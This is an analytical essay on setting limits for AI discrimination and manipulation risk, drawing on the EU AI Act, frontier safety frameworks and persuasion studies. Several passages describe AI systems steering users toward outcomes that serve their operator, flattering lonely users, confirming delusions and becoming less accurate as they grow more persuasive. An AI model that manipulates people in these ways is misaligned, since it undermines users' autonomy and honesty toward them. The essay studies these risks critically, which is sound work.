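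| What the university equalises | Places for A and B | Ratio of success rates | Qualified applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 4,250 and 750 | 0.71 | 50% of A, 50% of B |
| Success rates | 4,000 and 1,000 | 1 | 53% of A, 33% of B |

If the system gives qualified applicants the same chance in both groups, it fails the four-fifths rule. Equalizing the groups' success rates would make a qualified applicant from group A much more likely to be rejected than one from group B.

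Better software wouldn't resolve the conflict. Let q be the share of a group that is qualified, t the chance that a qualified applicant gets in, and f the chance that an unqualified one does. The group's success rate is

q × t + (1 − q) × f

If t and f are the same for both groups, the difference between their success rates is

(q for A − q for B) × (t − f)

If error rates are equal across groups, success rates can be equal only if the groups have the same share of qualified applicants or if being qualified makes no difference to an applicant's chances. A system that is any better than a lottery therefore can't equalise both when one group has a larger share of qualified applicants.

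Choosing a test means deciding what the university is responsible for. Someone who blames worse schools for group B's lower share of qualified applicants may want the university to help make up for that disadvantage, and will then prefer equal success rates. Someone who thinks the university should answer only for its own mistakes will prefer equal error rates. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) observes that such moral assumptions often remain implicit in both legal reasoning and computer science.

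The error test also depends on who decides which applicants are qualified. If the panel shares the prejudice of past admissions staff, it may overlook 300 qualified people in group B, and a system that repeats the prejudice will appear to treat the groups equally.

### A sample set of criteria

The admissions company could combine these tests in a plan like the following. The figures are illustrative, and another company could defend different ones.

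1. Absolute bar: the system may not change anyone's score because of ethnic origin, or because of a feature that mainly identifies one group and has no proven link to success on the course. No benefit justifies an exception.
2. Trigger for investigation: the company investigates if a group's success rate across the university is below 90% of the highest group's, or if the gap in any single course exceeds two standard errors.
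3. Less discriminatory alternatives: the company must adopt any version of the system that narrows the gap, provided that the first-year pass rate would fall by no more than one percentage point.
4. Remedies: if the company finds bias, the university rescores that year's applications and offers a place to everyone whom the corrected system would have admitted.
5. Monitoring: every year the university publishes success rates by group and course, and the number of applicants whose group it doesn't know.

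The absolute bar would forbid the five-point deduction for volunteers at the community association even in a year when nobody lost a place because of it. But many useful features, such as an applicant's school and choice of subjects, also contain information about ethnic origin, and the word "mainly" leaves the company to decide which ones to ban. Proof that a feature is linked to success may rest on grades from biased teachers. The bar would also stop the university from giving group B extra points to make up for past exclusion, though some people would consider this fairer than ignoring that exclusion.

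The trigger would require the company to investigate the corrected system, whose ratio is 0.88. If the cause was the popularity of medicine, the figures for each course would soon show it. However, 90% is as much a convention as 80%, and the university-wide test could miss a shortfall of 81 places for group B. The test for single courses will also produce false alarms, because chance alone creates a gap of more than two standard errors in about 1 comparison in 20. A university with 40 courses should expect about two a year.

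The duty to adopt alternatives does the most to reduce bias, but only if the company looks for them. The Office of Legal Counsel expects claimants to produce evidence of a better practice. Rejected applicants can hardly do that without access to the model, so the company should have to search and let outside reviewers check its work. Among 5,000 students, the limit of one percentage point also permits 50 more to fail their first year in exchange for a narrower gap, and the company would have to defend that trade-off. Its evidence would also be incomplete, because the university never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done.

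Rescoring comes too late for some applicants. By the time the company finds the bias, the courses may be full, and a rejected applicant may have started a degree elsewhere or taken a job. The university can offer a place for the following year, but it can't give back the lost year. It also can't identify people who never applied because they had heard that applicants like them did badly.

Monitoring requires the university to ask about ethnic origin, which itself interferes with privacy. Applicants who expect discrimination have the most reason to leave the question blank, so the figures may be least reliable for the group they are meant to protect.

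## Can a threshold be set for manipulation and loss of autonomy?

Suppose the admissions website steers hesitant applicants towards food science, equally often in both groups. The website could meet every criterion in the sample plan for discrimination, because nobody's score changes and the groups' success rates can stay equal. Some of the steered applicants will enjoy the course. Before the company can set a limit on steering, it has to say how steering differs from good advice.

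### Hidden influence

In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Persuasion openly gives someone reasons and leaves the decision to them. A university's website would be persuading applicants to choose food science if it told them, truthfully, that most food science graduates find work within a year. Coercion leaves someone with no acceptable alternative, and they know it. The university would be coercing applicants if it refused to consider anyone who didn't apply for food science.

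On this account, manipulation is hidden influence that exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions. The website manipulates an applicant when it detects that they are hesitating and labels food science "your best match" because the course has empty places.

Some philosophers deny that manipulation has to be hidden. A parent who says "after all I've done for you" is openly manipulating a child. Robert Noggle instead defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that ought to govern them. If manipulation has to be hidden, the company can stop manipulating applicants by explaining why they see food science. Under Noggle's definition, the website could explain everything and still manipulate applicants by playing on their fear of rejection.

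Manipulation is wrong largely because it undermines autonomy, which means governing one's own life. The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished the capacity to govern oneself from the condition of actually doing so. An applicant steered into food science still has the capacity, but did not govern this choice. Conversely, someone who lets a chatbot write all their letters may send the letters they would have wanted to write, while slowly losing the ability to write them.

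### Steered compared with what?

A website that offers courses has to list them in some order, and any order will influence somebody. An alphabetical list, for example, favours accounting over zoology. The company running the site therefore can't aim for zero influence and has to measure steering against a baseline.

Suppose 110 out of 1,000 hesitant applicants choose food science after using the website. The number who would have chosen it otherwise depends on the comparison:

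| Baseline | Would choose food science | Extra applicants steered |
|---|---|---|
| The website lists courses in random order | 60 | 50 |
| A human adviser talks to each applicant | 80 | 30 |
| Each applicant has full information and plenty of time | 100 | 10 |

The company can measure the first baseline with a simple experiment, but a random list is not obviously the right standard for advice. The second baseline is the service the website replaces, but human advisers may also be under pressure to fill courses. The third baseline comes closest to what autonomy means, but nobody can observe it.

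Asking the applicants doesn't settle the matter either. Unlike a patient given an accidental overdose, a student may later be glad to have ended up in food science. If the company rated severity by how many students regretted their choice, it would rate manipulation as less severe when it changed what students wanted as well as what they did. But if it ignored contented students' views, it would overrule their judgement about their own lives, which also shows little respect for their autonomy. People often come to like courses they chose by accident, so their contentment is weak evidence either way.

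The company also has to measure steering over the whole application process, because the effects of single prompts add up.

### What Europe bans

The EU has set a legal threshold for manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans certain manipulative systems outright, and has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the Commission adopted non-binding guidelines on how it interprets the ban, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*.

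The ban covers a system only if it meets all the conditions that DLA Piper (2025) lists. The table shows how they apply to the admissions website.

| Condition | The website |
|---|---|
| It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Probably, since it presents an empty course as the applicant's best match |
| Its objective or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Probably, for applicants who trust the label |
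| It causes a decision that the person would not otherwise have made | Yes, for someone who had meant to study medicine |
| It causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Unclear |

Lawyers disagree about whether the company must have meant to do this. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reads the guidelines as requiring an intention to cause significant harm when the technique is purposefully manipulative. DLA Piper and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* say the ban applies without an intention to deceive or manipulate. The Act supports the second reading, because it covers systems with the "effect" of distorting behaviour, and recital 29 adds that the harm need not be intended. This matters for software that learns. The company told its system to fill empty courses, and the system may have learned, without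 being instructed to, that hesitant people are the easiest to influence.

The harm condition is the hardest to meet. Privacy World describes significant harm as physical, psychological or financial. A student who would have become a doctor may earn much less in the food industry, and a lawyer could argue that this is significant financial harm. But if the website had used the same trick to move the student from food science to medicine, the student would have gained money, and the ban would probably not apply. Article 5(1)(a) treats manipulation as a cause of harm and does not count the loss of a free choice as a harm in itself.

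Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. EPR, a European network of organisations that provide services to disabled people, explains that it covers vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Hesitation is not on the list, but many applicants are 17, so the ban might cover a website that exploited their inexperience. It might also cover one that timed its prompts using the secret guesses about depression. This ban also requires significant harm.

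Other EU law shows that a ban can omit that condition. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the directive on audiovisual media prohibits subliminal techniques in advertising. A broadcaster that flashes a brand name too briefly for viewers to notice breaks the rule even if nobody buys anything.

Even if Article 5 permits a form of steering, the company may still have to judge its risk under Article 9. The Charter does not name a right to autonomy, so the company would have to connect the steering to another right, such as the right to private life or education.

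### A code that requires a threshold

The Commission also has a voluntary code of practice for companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. Following the code is one way to comply with the Act. The experts who led the drafting assumed that its safety chapter would cover only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*.

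The chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and "harmful manipulation". It describes the last as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. The means include persuasion as well as deception and personalised targeting, so the drafters did not follow Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum. An election campaign that persuades millions of voters with accurate arguments reaches enough people to meet this description, and only the word "distortion" excludes it.

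The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers for each of four risks, including manipulation. The tiers must describe a model's capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. For risks outside these four, a company may use another kind of criterion if tiers don't suit the risk, but for manipulation it must use tiers even if it believes that nobody knows how to measure manipulative ability.

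A signatory must then explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable. It must also add a safety margin and hold back any model that fails. The margin has to allow for tests that underestimate the model and for users who get around its safeguards.

This procedure is more demanding than Article 9's, but companies still choose the level. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* objected that an earlier draft gave providers significant leeway to decide when a model had reached the threshold for manipulating elections. The final code also leaves that decision to them. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that the code does not prescribe the template's sample tiers.

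### Google's threshold and OpenAI's exclusion

Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. The current version, from April 2026, still marks the threshold "exploratory". A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts, so that one could reasonably expect additional harm at a severe scale. Google DeepMind gives no figure for "substantially" or "severe", and describes research on the subject as nascent.

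Under this framework, Google DeepMind treats a model's risk as acceptable if the model is below all the thresholds. The framework sets lower, early thresholds for some other dangers, such as biological weapons, but not for manipulation. The manipulation threshold also covers only misuse, where someone uses the model to cause harm. It would not cover a chatbot that flatters lonely users into talking for longer if nobody was misusing it.

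If a model reaches the threshold, Google DeepMind may take into account what other public models can do. Releasing the model adds little risk when a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate how much extra harm a release will cause, but it is a poor justification to offer someone the model has manipulated, who can reply that manipulation isn't acceptable just because someone else is willing to do it.

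OpenAI moved in the opposite direction by removing persuasion from its safety framework in April 2025. In the first version, it had tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks and weapons, and graded it from "low" to "critical". The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI states that persuasion doesn't fit these criteria.

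Under this definition, a chatbot could change the result of an election without causing severe harm, as long as nobody died and the economy was not seriously damaged. Influence that builds up over years would also probably not count as immediate. OpenAI's definition of severity therefore excludes most manipulation, so the company does not have to show that its models manipulate people rarely or weakly.

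OpenAI can fairly argue that a framework for catastrophes should not cover everything. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it says it will address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. These measures could work well, but none sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would have to stop a release. Fortune (2025) reported that the revised framework split safety experts. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepted some of the changes but objected strongly to dropping persuasion from the framework.

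OpenAI may revise its framework again. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that another version was in preparation, although OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 version on 1 September. OpenAI has also signed the European code, so it needs measurable tiers for manipulation, even if they are not in its own framework.

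### Experiments on changing minds

A company that wants a measurable tier can test how well its model changes people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al.), the largest such study of 2025, reports three experiments with 76,977 people in which 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by as much as 51%, and better instructions by as much as 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual had a smaller effect.

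These figures are useful for the safety margin in the European code. If a company tests its model with ordinary instructions, a campaign with better ones may have a considerably larger effect than the company measured.

Salvi and colleagues found that personal information played a bigger role in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). They had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4, a model from 2023. When GPT-4 knew basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were 81% higher than with a human debater. The two studies used different models, issues and formats, so a company can't assume that either result applies to its own product.

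Neither result would make a good limit on manipulation, because both measure how much people changed their minds, not how the model persuaded them. Suppose the admissions company allowed its website to shift applicants' interest in a course by at most 5 points out of 100. A truthful warning that a course had lost its accreditation might shift interest by 30 points and break the rule, while a lie that shifted it by 4 points would pass. Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive made them less accurate. A company could build on this by setting a limit on false claims.

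Google DeepMind (2026) tried to measure manipulation more directly. Its researchers randomly assigned people to a baseline without AI or to a model with "non-explicit" or "explicit" steering. They recorded people's attitudes before and after, and observed what people did afterwards. They measured both efficacy (how well manipulation works) and propensity (how readily the model attempts it). Propensity is closer to what the admissions company needs, because a manipulative attempt can be wrong even if the applicant sees through it.

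### What happened in 1.5 million conversations

Experiments show what a model can do to volunteers over a short period. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use instead in *Who's in Charge?*, analysing 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, another copy of Claude read and rated the conversations.

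The researchers call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. The researchers usually couldn't see what users believed or did afterwards, so they mainly rated the potential for each problem as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, the potential for distorted beliefs is mild if Claude fails to correct a mistaken statistic and severe if it confirms a delusion about a government plot.

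| | Share of conversations | Number per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs that the user adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that the user took an action against their values | 0.018% | 18,000 |
| Severely vulnerable user | About 0.3% | About 300,000 |

Sharma and colleagues consider 100 million conversations a day a conservative figure for a large chatbot. At that scale, a problem that affects fewer than 1 conversation in 1,000 can occur tens of thousands of times a day. The calculation assumes that other chatbots and other weeks resemble Claude in December 2025. It also counts conversations rather than people, so the study can't show whether the 76,000 conversations a day involve 76,000 users or a much smaller number who return every day.

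The researchers probably undercounted actual harm. They looked for statements such as "it wasn't me" from users who regretted sending a message that Claude had written. This method misses users who never notice the problem or never come back to mention it.

A frequency of 0.076% is "probable" on the pump company's bands. Under the matrix, the risk would be acceptable if a distorted belief was a negligible harm, would have to be reduced if it was minor, and would rule out the product if it was major. The study provides a better estimate of frequency than most companies have for interferences with rights, but whether the risk is acceptable depends entirely on how severe the harm is rated.

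### Whose idea of a good life?

The four levels in the study measure a kind of severity, so a company could try to use them as a threshold, but it would need to accept the view of the good life behind them. Sharma and colleagues hold that people must discover their values for themselves, an idea they connect to the psychotherapist Carl Rogers. A conversation gets the best rating for value judgements when Claude offers several perspectives and helps users clarify their own values, and the worst when a user systematically hands moral judgement over to Claude, for instance by saying "I only trust your ethical guidance".

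Many people would accept this standard for a chatbot, but not everyone thinks a good life requires working out one's own values. A devout person may believe that moral questions should be settled by asking a religious authority and obeying. The researchers recognise that deference is not always disempowering, and give the examples of children, who rightly defer to their parents, and patients who treat doctors as authorities. They count deference as disempowering when it leads people away from their own values. But the rater can't see those values, so the scale rates what the user hands over.

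Sharma and colleagues also chose to measure outcomes rather than capacities. They do not count it as disempowerment if people forget how to navigate by the stars because they have satellite navigation. They would count a lost skill only if people needed it to see the world accurately or to act on their values. A teacher who wants students to be able to write without help would count the loss of that ability, and so would rate the same conversations differently.

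A threshold can't be based on users' own ratings. Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of "thumbs up" than average. Users may want to hand over some decisions. But a company that trained its chatbot on approval, or treated satisfied users as evidence of an acceptable risk, could end up with more of the behaviour that worried the researchers.

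The ratings are also less precise than they appear from the percentages. Over 95% of Claude's ratings came within one level of a human's, but a rater who always confused "moderate" with "severe" would also meet that test, so a threshold between those two levels needs closer agreement.

### What a criterion could cover

No company can defend a limit such as "at most 2% loss of autonomy", because loss of autonomy has no unit of measurement and no agreed baseline. The admissions company can still set criteria for how its website influences people. The figures below are illustrative.

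| Criterion | Rule | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Banned techniques | The website may not use signs of hesitation or distress to choose recommendations, or call a course a match for any reason except fit | Inspect the system's inputs and what the engineers trained it to achieve |
| Disclosure | At least 80% of test users can say why the website recommended a course | Ask them |
| Ease of exit | Applicants can turn recommendations off in one click, and change course without penalty until the deadline | Time them |
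| Trigger for investigation | Recommendations shift the share choosing any course by more than 2 percentage points | Show some applicants a random order and compare |

The list of banned techniques is the strongest of these because it requires no estimate of harm. The website breaks the rule when it calls an empty course the best match, whether the applicant is happy or unhappy. But the company can ban only techniques that somebody has thought of. A system barred from using hesitation could learn to use a correlated signal, such as how often an applicant scrolls back up the page.

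Disclosure deals with hidden influence. Testing what users know is a better measure of disclosure than counting published notices, which people may not read. But disclosure won't stop influence that works in the open. An applicant who knows that the university wants to fill places on its food science course may still give in to the fifth message saying that places are running out.

The trigger would flag the website in the earlier example, where recommendations raised the share choosing food science from 6% to 11%. With 1,000 applicants in each group, that gap is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. As with the four-fifths rule, the result is only a reason to investigate, because the 5-point increase could come from good advice that applicants were glad to have.

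Ease of exit is simple to measure and protects people who realise that something is wrong. It suits an admissions website, which applicants use for a few weeks, better than a chatbot that someone talks to every night. Sharma and colleagues give "I can't get through my day without you" as an example of severe dependency. A user who says that can close the window with one click but may still find it hard to stop, so a chatbot company would also have to monitor how many of its users have this difficulty.

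## Who should decide what is acceptable?

The limits in the admissions company's sample plans, such as a success ratio of 90% or a shift of 2 percentage points towards one course, are only examples. A real company would need a basis for setting its own limits. Safety researchers have looked to three sources: the risks people already bear, the risks they say they would accept, and the judgement of experts or politicians.

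### Risks that people already bear

The engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from behaviour in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). For activities such as driving, flying and hunting, Starr compared the chance of death per hour with the dollar value of the benefit. People seemed to accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they chose an activity than when others imposed it on them. The accepted risk also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

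Starr assumed that society had found, by trial and error, a nearly optimal balance between risks and benefits. This assumption is fairly plausible for driving, since drivers know that cars kill people and governments can adjust the rules in response to accident figures.

Suppose the university applied Starr's method to discrimination. Its records show that for 20 years staff admitted group B at 0.76 times the rate of group A, and nobody sued. The method would treat 0.76 as a level that society accepts. But rejected applicants couldn't see the bias, and those who suspected it had little power to change it. The people who tolerated it most easily lost nothing by it or got places because of it.

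Such a baseline would also be circular, because a system trained on the staff's decisions learns to reproduce them and would meet the 0.76 limit by copying the bias that produced the limit. Past tolerance is also a poor basis for setting a limit, since discrimination law exists largely to forbid practices that society used to tolerate.

The old figures can still help the university choose between the system and its staff, but they can't show that either is acceptable. If the staff discriminated more than the system does, going back to them would increase discrimination.

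### Risks that people say they would accept

For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, including handguns, nuclear power and vaccinations. The participants also judged how much safer each would have to be to become acceptable. They generally considered current risks too high, which is evidence against Starr's assumption that society had already found the right balance. But they were willing to accept greater risks for greater benefits.

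The university could ask applicants how much lower the rate of wrongful rejections would have to be to be acceptable. Suppose everyone in group A, which makes up 80% of applicants, is content with the present rate, and everyone in group B wants it ten times lower. If the university adopts the median answer, it will keep the present rate. Rights are supposed to protect people from this kind of result. The university could use group B's answer instead, but then it would have decided whose opinion counts before reading any replies.

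The answers would also depend on what applicants know. Few would think of objecting to secret guesses about depression unless the questionnaire mentioned them.

Surveys and past behaviour can therefore inform a limit on rights violations, but somebody still has to choose it, as ministers did for the industrial plants at Canvey Island.

### Providers marking their own work

Under the AI Act, the provider is the first to judge whether a system's risks are acceptable. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that most providers of high-risk systems also certify their own compliance. There is a good case for this, since the provider knows its system better than anyone else and can fix faults before anyone uses it.

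Data protection law has applied the same idea for several years. *DPIA* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the GDPR abolished a system in which organisations notified regulators in advance, and instead required organisations to assess risky uses of data themselves. If a high risk remains after safeguards, the organisation must consult the regulator, which has eight weeks to reply, or fourteen in complex cases. An organisation that rates the remaining risk as low doesn't have to consult the regulator, so its own rating helps determine whether anyone checks that rating.

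FC Barcelona, a football club with about 143,000 members, processed biometric data (bodily characteristics that can identify a person) when it updated its membership register in 2023. The club rated 14 of its 17 risks low, according to Rijo. PPC Land's *Spain fines FC Barcelona €500,000 for failing biometric data protection assessment* reports that Spain's data protection authority fined the club because its assessment did not meet the GDPR's requirements. Fierro Rodríguez, in *El ilícito uso de la biometría para el censo del FC Barcelona*, dates the decision to 18 December 2025.

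Fourteen low ratings don't prove that the club was dishonest, since many of the risks may really have been low. But a regulator can't tell from the number of low ratings whether an assessment is sound.

A second Spanish case shows more clearly that an assessment can fail to justify using a system at all. According to the law firm CMS, the authority fined the airport operator Aena €10,043,002, then a Spanish record, over its use of facial recognition to control passengers' access to parts of its airports. Aena's assessment had not shown that this was necessary and proportionate. The authority also suspended the system until Aena produced a proper assessment. Aena replied that it had made its assessments before the programmes began, that only passengers who asked for biometric access had used it, and that no data had leaked. Even if all of this is true, it doesn't answer the authority's objection,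 because a company can rate the risk of a leak accurately without considering whether it needs to scan faces.

Two Spanish fines can't show how common such failures are. FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers more ground, though it relies on interviews rather than a representative survey. According to ETUC, the interviews covered education, employment, migration, law enforcement and public benefits. Many of the people interviewed had no systematic way of assessing risks to rights. A fine may deter a company from risk hacking, but it won't help an honest one recognise discrimination. FRA also warns that the AI Act's broad definitions could create loopholes, which a company that doesn't understand the risks to rights may use without realising it.

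The evidence is no reason to stop providers from making the first assessment. According to ETUC, the agency's study shows that a rights-based approach is feasible. But the evidence counts against letting providers also decide how many violations are acceptable, because a company that doesn't know how to look for violations has no sound basis for that decision.

### Technical committees

Orwat and colleagues doubt that a standards body has the authority to choose the limit. They argue that rights such as dignity and non-discrimination are ambiguous, so anyone who assesses risks to them must decide what they mean, how to combine different risks, how to settle conflicts between values and how much risk to accept. For example, a committee that recommended equal error rates across groups over equal success rates in university admissions would be taking a position on whether universities should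 make up for bad schools. Such choices may lack democratic legitimacy if technical experts make them without a further political process.

Since 1985, EU product law has divided the work between lawmakers, who set the essential requirements, and standards bodies, which supply the technical details. The European Commission calls standardisation a private, "market driven and consensus-based" activity. It reviews the finished standards but cannot rewrite their technical content. This arrangement works for a product such as an infusion pump, because lawmakers want to prevent electric shocks and engineers know how much current is dangerous. In Article 9 of the AI Act, however, lawmakers left the goal itself undecided by not saying how much risk to people's rights is acceptable.

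Defenders of the committees can point out that prEN 18228 sets a procedure, not a level of acceptable risk, so the committee isn't deciding how much discrimination Europe will allow. But the provider then has to decide, and the procedure still affects the result. If a standard counts lawful interferences with rights as harms, for example, the admissions company has to record a secret profile that it could have left out if the standard counted only damage.

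The European Commission's checklist for reviewing standards makes the reply harder to defend. Under the checklist, a harmonised standard should be clear enough to leave "no room for arbitrary choices", but should also avoid interpreting legal requirements. These two demands conflict on acceptable risk. A committee would be interpreting Article 9 if it set a level of acceptable risk, but leaving the level out would give companies a great deal of choice. The committee could instead prescribe how a company must justify its level, but two companies could follow the same steps and arrive at different levels.

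People also disagree about who controls the committee. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It took the complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The European Commission answered with a 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. But only 146 of the 195 eligible participants responded, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). If the other 49 all worked for industry, those groups' share of eligible participants could be as low as 38%.

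The category of "independents" is also hard to check. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted consultants to name their clients, but the committee's online platform currently shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. The European Commission considers industry's central role reasonable, because the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. That is a good reason to include companies, but a weaker one for keeping secret who employs the experts.

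The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (April 2026) explained that secrecy in standard-setting matters because harmonised standards are part of EU law and may affect fundamental rights. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing finished standards, but it did not rule on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The European Commission had argued that these documents are not law and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

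In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision dated 25 November, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. Published minutes would let a rejected applicant learn why the committee defined harm as it did and who argued for a narrower definition, but they would not give the applicant a vote.

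The Commission has proposed a new regulation on standardisation, which may soon change the rules for standards bodies. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe.

### Parliaments, regulators and courts

Elected lawmakers have a stronger claim than a committee to decide how much risk people must bear, because voters can remove them. They have already used this authority to ban some uses of AI. But the AI Act took about three years to get from proposal to law, and no parliament can write a separate limit for every admissions system. Elections also favour majorities, so they offer little protection to a minority such as group B.

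The European Commission could act faster by replacing an inadequate standard with its own "common specifications". It had no plans to do so when it answered the Ombudsman, but would reconsider if the finished standards failed its review. It was also considering guidance to fill the gaps left by late standards.

A regulator is better placed to set detailed criteria. HSE published its limits on the risk of death, gave its reasons and applied the same framework to every employer. An AI regulator could similarly publish the size of the gap in success rates that any university must investigate. It would see results from many systems, while each company sees only its own, and it would have no commercial interest in the outcome. Regulators' main weakness so far has been acting late. The Spanish authority ruled on FC Barcelona's assessment long after the club had processed the data.

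Courts hear from victims and give public reasons, but only when somebody sues, and applicants who don't know about a bias won't sue. Orwat and colleagues add that rules written for judges to interpret in context, after the event, are hard to turn into general standards for use beforehand. If a court finds that one university's admissions gap was unjustified, other universities still won't know how large a gap the law allows. Unlike the other bodies, courts can overturn a law that violates a right even when a majority supports it.

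These strengths suggest a division of work. Lawmakers should set the absolute bars, since no company or official should be able to trade those away. Regulators should set the numerical triggers for each type of use and revise them as evidence accumulates. Lawmakers would have to give regulators this task expressly, because an official who chose a number without a mandate would have the same legitimacy problem as a technical committee. Providers should estimate the risks and justify any that remain, and courts should hear challenges to all of these decisions.

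### The people who bear the harm

A limit could go through all these bodies without anyone speaking to a rejected applicant. Even the GDPR requires organisations to seek the views of the people concerned, or their representatives, only "where appropriate", as Rijo notes. A guide to fundamental rights impact assessments from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights goes further. ETUC says it calls for involving people who may be affected, suitable proxies and rights experts.

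The AI standards committee has had a task group on inclusiveness since January 2023, and the EU funds several organisations to represent groups such as consumers and workers. According to the European Commission, its grants average €1.37 million a year for the consumer body ANEC and €366,000 for the trade unions' confederation, for work on all kinds of standards, not only AI. ANEC has experts in all the committee's working groups. But the Commission acknowledges that the length and cost of the process still make it hard for such organisations to contribute. Its figures cover funding and attendance, not whether anyone's contribution changed a standard.

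Two experiments outside standards-setting measured a change when the public or affected groups helped set a system's rules. For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with an American charity that distributes surplus food. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each helped build a model of how they would choose between recipients, and an algorithm combined the models' votes. In a test on past donations, the algorithm directed more food to needier areas. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Saffron Huang and colleagues had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. A model trained on these rules was about as capable as one trained on rules written by the developer, Anthropic, and showed less social bias in tests.

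Participation can therefore improve a system. But neither project asked participants to decide how much harm was acceptable, and the 1,000 Americans represented the general public rather than people a chatbot had harmed.

The admissions company would do better to consult a panel of past applicants, chosen by lot and including many rejected applicants from group B, than the student union, whose members were all admitted. Panel members might recognise the community association on a list of features and explain who volunteers there, which the engineers may not know. This would partly solve the problem that nobody can identify the victims in advance.

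If the panel approves a limit of 20 wrongful rejections a year, the company still can't claim that the 20 people rejected consented. Even their consent might not have been enough. Aena's passengers had asked for facial recognition, but the Spanish authority still required Aena to show that the technology was necessary and proportionate.

The law already restricts what representatives can give away. Under the Racial Equality Directive, discriminatory terms must be open to challenge even in a collective agreement, so a union can't sign away its members' right to equal treatment. The US Supreme Court took a similar view in *Alexander v. Gardner-Denver* (1974), holding that a union may give up its members' right to strike but not their rights under Title VII. In *14 Penn Plaza v. Pyett* (2009), it allowed a union to agree that members would take discrimination claims to arbitration instead of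 court, but the union still could not waive the claims themselves.

By the same reasoning, the panel could choose between complaints procedures, or between several lawful tests of fairness, but it could not accept discrimination on behalf of those who will suffer it. It could still agree to a limit above zero, because a limit only determines whether the company may run the system and doesn't cancel anyone's claim. Similarly, an employer who meets HSE's limits can still owe compensation to an injured worker. The university could therefore let the panel veto the limit, which would stop the company from going ahead. Even if the panel agreed to the limit, each of the 20 could still demand a place.
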